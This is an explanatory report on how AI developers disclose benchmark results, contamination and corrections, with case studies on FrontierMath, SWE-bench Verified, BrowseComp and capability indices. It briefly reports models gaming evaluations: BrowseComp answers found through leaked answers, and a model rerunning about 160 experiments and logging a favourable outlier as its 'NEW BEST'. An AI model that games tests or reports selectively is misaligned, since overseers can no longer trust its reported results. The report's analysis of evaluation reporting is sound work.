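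Example questions help readers judge what a test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues found the results hard to interpret because they couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or complex plans. A single example, with the dangerous parts removed, would have made the results much easier to interpret.

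A developer also has to explain how it got from its scores to its conclusion. In 2025, critics complained that companies' reports mostly failed to support their safety conclusions. For example, OpenAI said in its system card for o3 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The model matched or beat experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold for high risk, without explaining why the scores supported that conclusion or what result would have changed it. The conclusion may have been right, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, but readers can't check OpenAI's reasoning without that explanation.

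Anthropic was clearer about some of the biology tests in its Mythos Preview card. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Anthropic said that a median rating of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. A sign that the model might have reached the higher CB-2 threshold would require a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4, so readers can see that the results met the first criterion but not the second.

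The same card is much less clear about whether Mythos Preview could greatly speed up AI research. The model was too capable for the automated tests to be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic published several examples of the model's mistakes to support this judgement, but admitted that it was difficult to show outsiders the basis for it, which leaves anyone who disagrees with little to check.

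### How the reporting standards differ

Medicine has long had standard guidelines for reporting clinical trials, while AI has several competing proposals that differ mainly in the problem each is meant to solve.

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, focuses on whether a published test supports a claim about danger. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and produced a checklist of 28 criteria for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. Each criterion has a minimum level and a level for full credit, so outsiders can use the checklist to grade a developer's report. The checklist covers only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a complete description of a poor test.

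Two other proposals have similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of each model's results, meant to be easy for developers to write and customers to read. Its sample cards use information that developers had already published. The card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base lists 11 benchmarks of the model's abilities but gives no metric for six of them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a database that combines results from many sources and automatically flags missing details.

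*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the testers. Even if a test is sound, readers need to know who ran it, who paid for it, how much access the testers had and whether anyone independent reviewed their work.

Governments have written guidance too. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, that gives voluntary advice on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. The NAAIMES guidance builds on that draft. Guidance from Canada's ISED is more general and applies to every kind of evaluator, including developers.

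| Standard | What it covers | What it asks for besides scores and basic settings | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Example question, human baseline, results that would change the conclusion, disagreements about the results | Other subjects, trials with human users |
| EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | One model's results, in brief | Languages tested, outside risk assessments, a way to challenge claims | Separate fields for budgets, attempts and excluded runs |
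| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Published results for thousands of models | Who reported each score, whether other testers got a different one | Decisions made before the test, except through links |
| Audit cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Any evaluation report | Testers' expertise, access, funding and independence | Most technical details, which it leaves to other standards |
| AI 800-2 draft, by NIST | Automated benchmarks | Results for each question, transcripts, carefully qualified claims | Other kinds of test |
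| Guidance by ISED | Any evaluator | Purpose of the test, conflicts of interest, what to withhold and from whom | A detailed checklist |

As the kernel test shows, a developer could comply with one disclosure standard and still leave out what readers most need to know. STREAM's criteria would require Anthropic to describe how it elicited the model's performance and to give results under alternative conditions, so readers should see both the 190-fold and the 427-fold speedups. An EvalCard has columns for different ways of prompting but none for the scaffold, which might get only a footnote. An audit card would show that Anthropic had tested its own model.

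Voluntary standards can also require very little disclosure. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, drafted a template for NIST that requires developers to identify the model but makes the evaluation section optional. They left most fields optional so that the template would suit all kinds of organisations and models, and added a more detailed profile for organisations that want one.

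### How much developers disclose

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to mark three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one company, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report included an example question, a full description of the elicitation or a specific result that would have overturned its conclusions.

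Disclosure for individual tests was much worse than this combined total suggests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies could improve a lot just by copying each other. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

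Some caution is needed with these marks because the three markers had helped to write STREAM, and it did not exist when the companies published their reports. But two people marked most of the tests independently, and the companies had a chance to object. The markers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so a typical report would probably have scored lower.

Staufer and colleagues scored a wider group of 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points on nine topics, and the average was 0.86. Scores were highest for acknowledging limitations (1.30) and saying what the testers had evaluated (1.25), and lowest for describing the testers' access and resources (0.35) and how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Average scores also varied within a single company, from 0.56 to 1.44 across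 Google DeepMind's four documents.

Reuel and colleagues made the largest and most recent measurement, which covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these details and the developers' contained none.

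Developers may disclose more than that zero suggests. Contributors fill the database by converting published sources into records, so it may show a blank when a developer described a setting in its system card but nobody copied it across. Even so, details in 200-page documents are hard to use for anyone comparing hundreds of scores.

In the same study, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one party, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Any of the settings described above could explain such a difference, but readers can't tell which if testers don't report them.

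Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined whether evidence supported 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment in model documentation. It judged 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University project that runs the same tests on many models. The results therefore provide little evidence about the long system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with their leading models.

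Developers are especially secretive about training data. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies a point for each item of information they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic three points for the first 18 items, which all concern training data. For 11 of the 15 items that earned no point, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. These scores don't measure how well Anthropic describes its tests, but outsiders who know so little about the training data will struggle to work out whether it included the test questions.

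### Why developers withhold details, and who else could see them

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Published test questions could leak into later models' training data or help someone build a weapon. A detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. A prompt or scaffold that greatly improves a model's performance may also be valuable to competitors.

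Disclosure also takes time. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often produce their reports on tight commercial schedules, and Reuel and colleagues say that forms that evaluators must fill in by hand have never become popular. Amironesei and Dunietz add that longer documents are harder to read and to keep up to date. They suggest writing different versions for different audiences, although that means more work for the developer.

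These are reasons to withhold test questions, attack methods and some of the code, but not the number of attempts, the number of excluded runs, the margin of error or the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Disclosing the last four wouldn't help an attacker, and a competitor would learn very little from them. Developers can also report the effect of a secret method without explaining how it works. Anthropic's table gives the 427-fold speedup without describing the experimental scaffold, and readers can tell from the number alone that the standard scaffold understated what Opus 4.6 could do.

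When details really are sensitive, ISED recommends telling different audiences different amounts. The public would get enough to understand the results, such as a general description of the questions and perhaps some harmless examples. Governments and other trusted organisations could see more, under suitable controls. An outside evaluator that ran the test would give the developer its detailed findings, including any weaknesses, so that the developer could fix them.

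McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for developers' own tests. The company would show the sensitive details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that organisation in its report. When Reed and colleagues marked the three reports, they were willing to accept such a statement in place of details a company had withheld for security reasons.

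In its Mythos Preview card, Anthropic needed to show that the recent jump in its models' abilities did not mean AI was already speeding up AI research. Its most direct evidence was that human researchers had made the advances behind the jump without significant help from AI. Anthropic said it could not publish the details because they were sensitive, but that it had given more information to external reviewers.

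This helps the public only if the reviewers say what they saw and what they concluded. The statement "we shared further details with external experts" could mean that the experts checked every prompt, log and excluded run, or that they listened to a short presentation. Readers would also want to know who chose the reviewers, who paid them and whether they were free to disagree in public. Audit cards include these questions, and testers' access and independence were the two lowest-scoring topics in the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined.

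## Where did the test questions come from, and who has seen them?

A developer can describe every setting of a test and still mislead readers if the model saw the questions during training. To judge how likely it is that the model saw them, readers need a record of where the questions came from and who has seen them. A good record would have eight entries.

| Entry | What a reader can infer from it |
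|---|---|
| Authors | Whether they know the subject, and whether they work for a company whose models take the test |
| Funder | Who had an interest in the results, and may have received early access in return |
| Owner | Who can grant or refuse access to the questions |
| Creation date | Whether the questions existed when a developer collected its training data |
| Licence | Whether other people may copy the questions, rerun the test and publish the results |
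| Access list | Who has seen the questions, the solutions or both, and since when |
| Known errors | How high a score a model could reach without luck or inside knowledge |
| Checks against training data | How someone looked for copies, and what kinds of copy the search would have missed |

The access list should separate questions from solutions, because a company that has only the questions must solve them before it can train a model on the answers. It should also cover the computers that run the test, since sending a question to a model usually means sending it to the model's developer. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

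Few test sets come with a record like this. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) proposes a short form that developers would attach to each score, with "unknown" as a valid answer. "Unknown" is more useful than a blank, which could mean that the developer never considered the question.

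### How contamination raises a score

Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test without having seen them before. If 20% of the questions were in its training data, and it gets 90% of those right, its score will be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, or 58%.

A reader who knew which questions had leaked could drop them, but the score might still be too high. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, extra training on copies of half the questions in a benchmark. On some benchmarks, its performance rose by about 20% both on those questions and on the half it had not seen. It did not usually improve on related benchmarks, so it had got better at one test without becoming more capable in general.

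The team also searched Olmo 3's actual training data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the model's developers had reported results. The copies were in the data for the last stage of training, during which the model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this rise.

Test questions can get into training data by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes: developers' software collects the test files from the web, people discuss the questions in blog posts and teaching materials, and the datasets used for later training contain similar questions. Some developers may also add test questions deliberately to raise their scores.

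Keeping the questions secret does not solve the whole problem. Angulo and colleagues point out that a model may have read the source a question was based on, or learned how an event turned out before being asked to "predict" it. It may also have practised so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern, or it may find the answer during the test. Epoch AI describes a related case in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of Epoch's private mathematics problems, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint.

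### How people look for contamination

The simplest check is to search the training data for strings of words that also appear in the test. This finds exact copies but misses translations and rewordings. Searching by meaning finds more. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its main training data this way, and found problems equivalent to 78% of those in CodeForces, a programming benchmark. They used an AI model to judge which problems were equivalent, so the figure is approximate.

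Test authors can make copies of their questions easier to find by adding a canary string, a long random code, to their files. Developers can then remove any document that contains the string from their training data. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string from the BIG-bench benchmark. Their training data must therefore have included documents with that string, but not necessarily the test questions, because some blog posts about AI testing also contain it. Google chooses to filter out benchmark text by other methods. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on the questions, because people often copy them without it.

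If the questions have dates, outsiders can compare a model's scores on those written before and after its training cutoff, the date on which its training data end. Suppose it gets 60% of 200 older questions right and 45% of 200 newer ones. The gap is about three times its standard error of 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the newer questions may be harder. To check, outsiders can test an older model whose training data end before any of the questions were written. If that model shows a similar gap, contamination is probably not the cause.

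Newly written questions avoid direct copying only for a while. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets.

Researchers have also tried to detect contamination from a model's behaviour. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models, and the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One method shows the model a few questions from a test and measures whether they make it more confident about another question from the same test. Examples usually help, so if they don't, the model may already have memorised the test. In one experiment, this method flagged all 32 cases, but the models had trained on the data in only 16. Another method got 28 of the 32 right, but it needs a set of very similar questions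 that the model has definitely never seen.

These methods are poor substitutes for searching the training data, but outsiders can't search the data for models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Spiesberger's team could find the ZebraLogic copies only because Olmo 3's data are public. The developer of a closed model can search the data itself, but readers then have to trust its account of the search in addition to the score it reports.

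A developer can at least report how much a result depends on answers the model may have memorised. *Section 6*, a reader's summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic filtered out programming benchmark answers that looked memorised, and that the model's improvement remained however strict the filter was. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination.

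### Who had access to FrontierMath?

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%.

That day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025, a contractor complained in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email each other about the problems.

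Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions and had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. However, the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work.

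Besiroglu also said that a holdout set, which OpenAI had not seen, would let Epoch check the company's results, but Epoch was still writing that set. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set. OpenAI was to receive the 50 holdout questions but not their solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that this was not the test Glazer had promised, because OpenAI would still see the questions.

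Critics suspected that OpenAI had used the FrontierMath problems to improve o3, but they showed only that it had the opportunity. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that the company had not yet answered a question about the suspected use. In the online discussion, one commenter quoted OpenAI as saying that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

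OpenAI could have benefited from the problems without training on them, for example by testing several versions of o3 and keeping the one with the highest score. A promise not to train on a test set doesn't cover this kind of use, and outsiders would find it hard to check even that promise.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, noted that both the model and the test had changed since December. OpenAI had used 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Epoch added that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power. According to a report on BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version of o3, said that the public version was a different model and that every version on sale used less computing power. OpenAI's 25% score may therefore have been genuine, but it was a poor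 guide to the product customers could buy.

Epoch has since used held-out problems to check later OpenAI models. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 hardest-tier problems that OpenAI had and 50% of the 20 that it did not, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch found that this difference was not statistically significant, but only 53 solutions were held out. The margin of error on the 10-point gap is therefore about plus or minus 15 points, so the comparison could have missed a considerable advantage. It would also miss any training that improved scores on both groups, as happened in the Olmo 3 experiments.

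Epoch promised that in future it would disclose funding and access from the start. It now lists which problems and solutions OpenAI has, and OpenAI doesn't have the questions or solutions for the 20 held-out problems in the hardest tier. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it would have published the result whatever it was. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page describes a newer set of unsolved problems. Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions to these problems, and promises not to give any organisation exclusive access.

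### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had a much more open history. Its tasks came from real bugs in 12 public software projects. A model had to write a fix that passed tests it could not see. OpenAI created the Verified version in August 2024 by asking experts to review 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500. Developers then used it widely when they released new models.

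On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the task description, such as the name of a function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had not requested.

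These percentages imply about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

The flawed tasks also helped reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from later versions of the software.

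OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns for each. A version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many tasks were affected. The examples are good evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but they don't show how much this raised their scores.

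OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers but did not name another replacement.

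If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had such weak tests that incomplete fixes could pass, which raises scores. Others rejected correct fixes, which lowers scores, so readers can't correct for both problems by subtracting a fixed number of points.

### Should test questions be public or private?

When test questions are public, anyone can repeat the test and look for mistakes, but the questions easily end up in training data. Keeping them private makes them harder to copy but prevents outsiders from inspecting them. FrontierMath had been in use for about 18 months when Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according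 to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If more people had been able to read the problems, they might have found the errors sooner. But publishing questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them, as the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro show.

A private test gives readers stronger evidence if someone other than the developer controls it. For *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch itself entered FrontierMath problems into a new AI system, and the system's developers never saw them. A developer's internal benchmarks, including those in Anthropic's capability index, are visible only to the company, which wants to advertise its model as well as measure it. The company can use them repeatedly while it improves the model, and nobody outside can check them for errors or leaked answers.

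In mathematics, test authors can sometimes publish the questions without giving away the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026, and models must submit proofs that a computer can check. Models had no published solutions to memorise, and anyone can verify a success. Because the list is fixed, readers can also see which problems a model failed to solve. Developers rarely announce such failures when they try famous problems on their own. However, once someone publishes a solution to a problem, later models could memorise it, and few other subjects have answers that a computer can check as reliably.

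## How should corrections and changes of method be recorded?

When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, it gave the corrected problem set a new version number to show that scores on it were not comparable with earlier scores. Developers' results also change after publication, sometimes within a day. Readers who relied on the original figure need to know whether it was wrong or is only out of date.

### Five ways a published result can change

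A revision log should keep different kinds of change apart, because they affect older results differently. A developer may correct a misreported figure, get a different score when it reruns the same test, change the scoring rule or the questions, shift a scale of its own, or draw a new conclusion from unchanged scores.

| Kind of change | Example from Anthropic's system cards | What happens to older results |
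|---|---|---|
| Corrected error | A misprinted test result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The wrong figure goes and the others stand |
| Rerun | The same test on one fixed type of processor | Other models need the same rerun |
| New scoring rule or test set | Better detection of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam | Other models need rescoring |
| Rescaling | A capability index anchored to a different model | Every old value needs converting |
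| Changed conclusion | The risk from misaligned models, raised from "very low" to "low" | The scores stand but the old claim doesn't |

The first two examples concern the same result. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic explained in its June 2026 card for Fable 5 that the card for Sonnet 4.6 had misprinted the speedup as 16.53-fold, when the company's analysis had produced 22.33-fold. The processor had also varied from run to run, which affected the timings. Anthropic repeated the test for ten models on a single type of processor, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 35.52-fold. Readers of a log with only the first and last figures would think that retesting had more than doubled the score, but the rerun raised it by 59% and the rest of the difference came from the misprint.

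A rerun needs a stated reason, because otherwise it just gives the tester another chance at a good score. For example, when someone at Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST". The stable median in its own notes was about 7.58 microseconds.

Changes in scoring can look like changes in the model, as when Google DeepMind's score for AI research skills jumped because the company counted several attempts instead of one.

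Readers can also find it hard to tell a corrected error from a changed conclusion. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of the Fable 5 card, changing its description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" because the summary contradicted a later section. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the assessment itself from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

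A conclusion can keep the same wording but change in meaning when the threshold it refers to is redefined. In May 2026, Anthropic published the old and new definitions of its CB-2 threshold for biological and chemical weapons side by side. The old definition covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such work needs. Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes that its earlier claims that models did not reach the threshold hold under both definitions.

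Readers may doubt that, because giving significant help sounds easier than replacing an expert. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which also required the potential for much greater damage. But readers can raise the question only because Anthropic published both definitions.

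### What a good entry contains

A good changelog entry gives the old and new values, the cause of the change, the claims affected, the date and a link to the old version. One of the fullest is in the changelog Anthropic added to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It concerns BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well models find obscure facts on the web.

On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the model's best score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A better method of detecting cheating had found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way, and Anthropic marked them wrong. It also lowered the score for a team of agents from 86.81% to 86.57%. The new method had flagged 11 of the team's questions. Anthropic reran them with the leaked answers blocked, and the agents still got eight right.

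BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so losing three correct answers lowers the score by 0.24 points. Readers can check that this matches both corrections. They can also see that Anthropic treated the two cases differently. If it had marked all 11 of the team's flagged answers wrong, as it did for the single agent, the team's score would have been about 85.9%. The choice of treatment affected the team's score more than the correction did. Rerunning the questions seems fairer to the model, but it would have been better to do so in both cases.

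Anthropic also said which charts had changed and that it had rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so scores for the other setups may still be slightly too high. Anthropic did not link to the card's earlier versions. A version without a changelog and one with entries up to 10 February are still online at separate addresses, but readers have to find them. People outside the company need an old version to check that a changelog lists every change.

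Dating a correction protects people who used the old figure, because it shows that anyone who quoted 83.97% in February was quoting the published score correctly. Stating which claims are affected saves readers even more work, since most of them want to know whether a conclusion still stands and care little about a quarter-point change in the score.

### Where developers put their corrections

Anthropic's recent cards open with a changelog, but the entries vary a lot. The entry for Mythos Preview appeared a day after publication, in April 2026. Anthropic had fixed two model names, removed a quotation that came from a different model, and given its capability index a clearer name. It had also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that had assessed the model's welfare, but didn't explain in the entry what was wrong with the first account. The changelog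 for Opus 4.8 has one line, about a token limit.

The log for Fable 5 is longer. Anthropic explained that it had described a change in grading for BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, that it had not yet made when it ran the test. Readers can tell from the entry that the description was wrong but the scores were unaffected. Anthropic also rewrote passages about safeguards because it had changed the product's safeguards two days after release, so the card now describes a slightly different product from the one customers first received.

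An important correction can be easy to miss in a changelog that also lists typing errors. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced a chart of Claude Opus 4.5's scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The original chart showed scores on the public test questions. Anthropic had said that it trained the model only on the public training questions, but it had also trained it on those test questions. The new chart showed scores on a separate set that the model had not trained on. This correction affected whether readers should believe the original chart at all, yet the changelog gives neither the old scores nor the new ones.

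Other corrections appear only in the card for a later model. Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 scores affected by the bug that had limited how much text models could take in, but it did so only in its card for Mythos Preview and didn't print the old scores beside the new ones. In the same card, it warned that its results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, might not match earlier ones because the grader had marked some correct solutions wrong, and it again left out the old values. People who look up an older model will usually open that model's card, so a log should track each result across documents.

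Anthropic's best record of this kind covers its rerun of the training-speed test. A table shows each model's published value, its new value and the percentage difference. However, the table lists 42.42-fold as the published value for Mythos Preview, whereas Anthropic had published 51.91-fold in April. The rerun raised the score by 17% from the April figure, not the 43% shown in the table. Anthropic does not explain the discrepancy there, and a link to the original result might have exposed it before publication.

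OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) instead contains a warning that readers should generally not compare scores in earlier cards with the latest ones unless both are in the same table, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change. The warning appears in a section about disallowed content, but capability scores have the same problem. It may prevent some bad comparisons, but readers still can't tell from it which grader or dataset changed, or how much the scores moved.

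OpenAI handled another change of method much better. Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help doctors, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It publishes the scores before and after this adjustment, along with the average answer length. The new version of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2,894 characters, so its score fell by about 2.6 points, from 56.6 to 54.0. Anyone can repeat that calculation or use the original score instead.

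A developer could also edit a page without telling anyone. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that automatically tracks changes to company documents, recorded 20 changes to OpenAI's web page for the GPT-5 system card between July and September 2026. It described 15 of them, all to headings or links to other articles, and gave no description of the other five. ConductAtlas did not document any silent change to a result, but this is weak evidence about the full card because the page it tracked has only about 13 sentences. A monitor like this also produces many trivial alerts, and a person would have to read them to notice a serious one.

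### Why an index changes when nobody has retested the model

A capability index needs a log even if every score in it is correct. Epoch AI calculates the ECI by treating each benchmark score as the result of a model's capability (C), the benchmark's difficulty (D) and a slope (a), which sets how quickly scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If the slope is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, one 10 points more capable should score 73%, and one 30 points more capable should score 95%. Going from 50% to 52% takes less than one point on the index, while going from 95% to 97% takes more than five. A few corrected answers therefore imply a larger difference in capability on a benchmark that models have almost solved, although the fit also gives such benchmarks less weight.

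Epoch estimates all the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together from the whole table of scores, so new results for one model can change the estimate for another. Suppose model A scored 50% on two benchmarks, both with an estimated difficulty of 150, so its estimated capability is also 150. Newer models then do worse than expected on the second benchmark, and its estimated difficulty rises to 152. If the two benchmarks have equal weight, model A's estimated capability rises to about 151, even though nobody has retested it.

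The formula leaves open where the scale starts and how large a point is. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and says it may reconsider these anchors. A score of 155 is meaningful only in comparison with another model's score.

Anthropic's AECI uses the same method as Epoch's index but different data. In April 2026, it covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so the common scale depends on a small number of results. Anthropic warns readers not to compare its values directly with Epoch's. It also says that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure its best models precisely, and that it is most uncertain about which benchmarks to include.

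The selection of evaluations has changed between cards. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches. It sensibly recalculated the scores of two other models on the same 11, which put Opus 4.8 (155.5) between Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3). Two weeks later, it used 67 evaluations for Mythos 5, which scored 161.29.

Anthropic refits the whole index each time and says that the resulting shifts in old values are well within its error bars. But an old value could move by more than the gap between two models and still be within those error bars. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.32 to 165.39, about four points either way, while its lead over the best version of Mythos Preview was only 2.4 points. To compare the two models, readers need values from the same fit, which Anthropic provided here by restating the score for Mythos Preview.

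### The wrong Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original in June 2024 and an upgrade four months later. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blog post by a statistical consultant, points out that in the Mythos Preview card Anthropic had set the upgrade's score to 130, whereas Epoch sets the original's score to 130. Anthropic corrected the mistake nine days after the Mythos card, in its card for Opus 4.7.

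Suppose the upgrade is really three points better than the original and GPT-5 stays at 150. The upgrade is then 17 points below GPT-5 on the correct scale, but the wrong anchor makes the gap 20 points. All other gaps grow by the same factor, 20/17, or about 1.18.

| | Correct anchor | Wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 126.5 |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 133 | 130 |
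| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 |
| Earlier progress, points per year | 13.6 | 16.0 |
| Later progress, points per year | 27.2 | 32.0 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 2 | 2 |

The last row is the same in both columns because a linear rescaling turns each capability C into p + qC, where p and q are constants. Subtracting one model's value from another's cancels p, so each yearly rate is multiplied by q, and dividing one rate by another cancels q. The error therefore didn't affect the ratios Anthropic used to look for faster progress, but it would have misled anyone who relied on points alone. Epoch had found that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On the stretched scale, a doubling would correspond to about 5.9 points.

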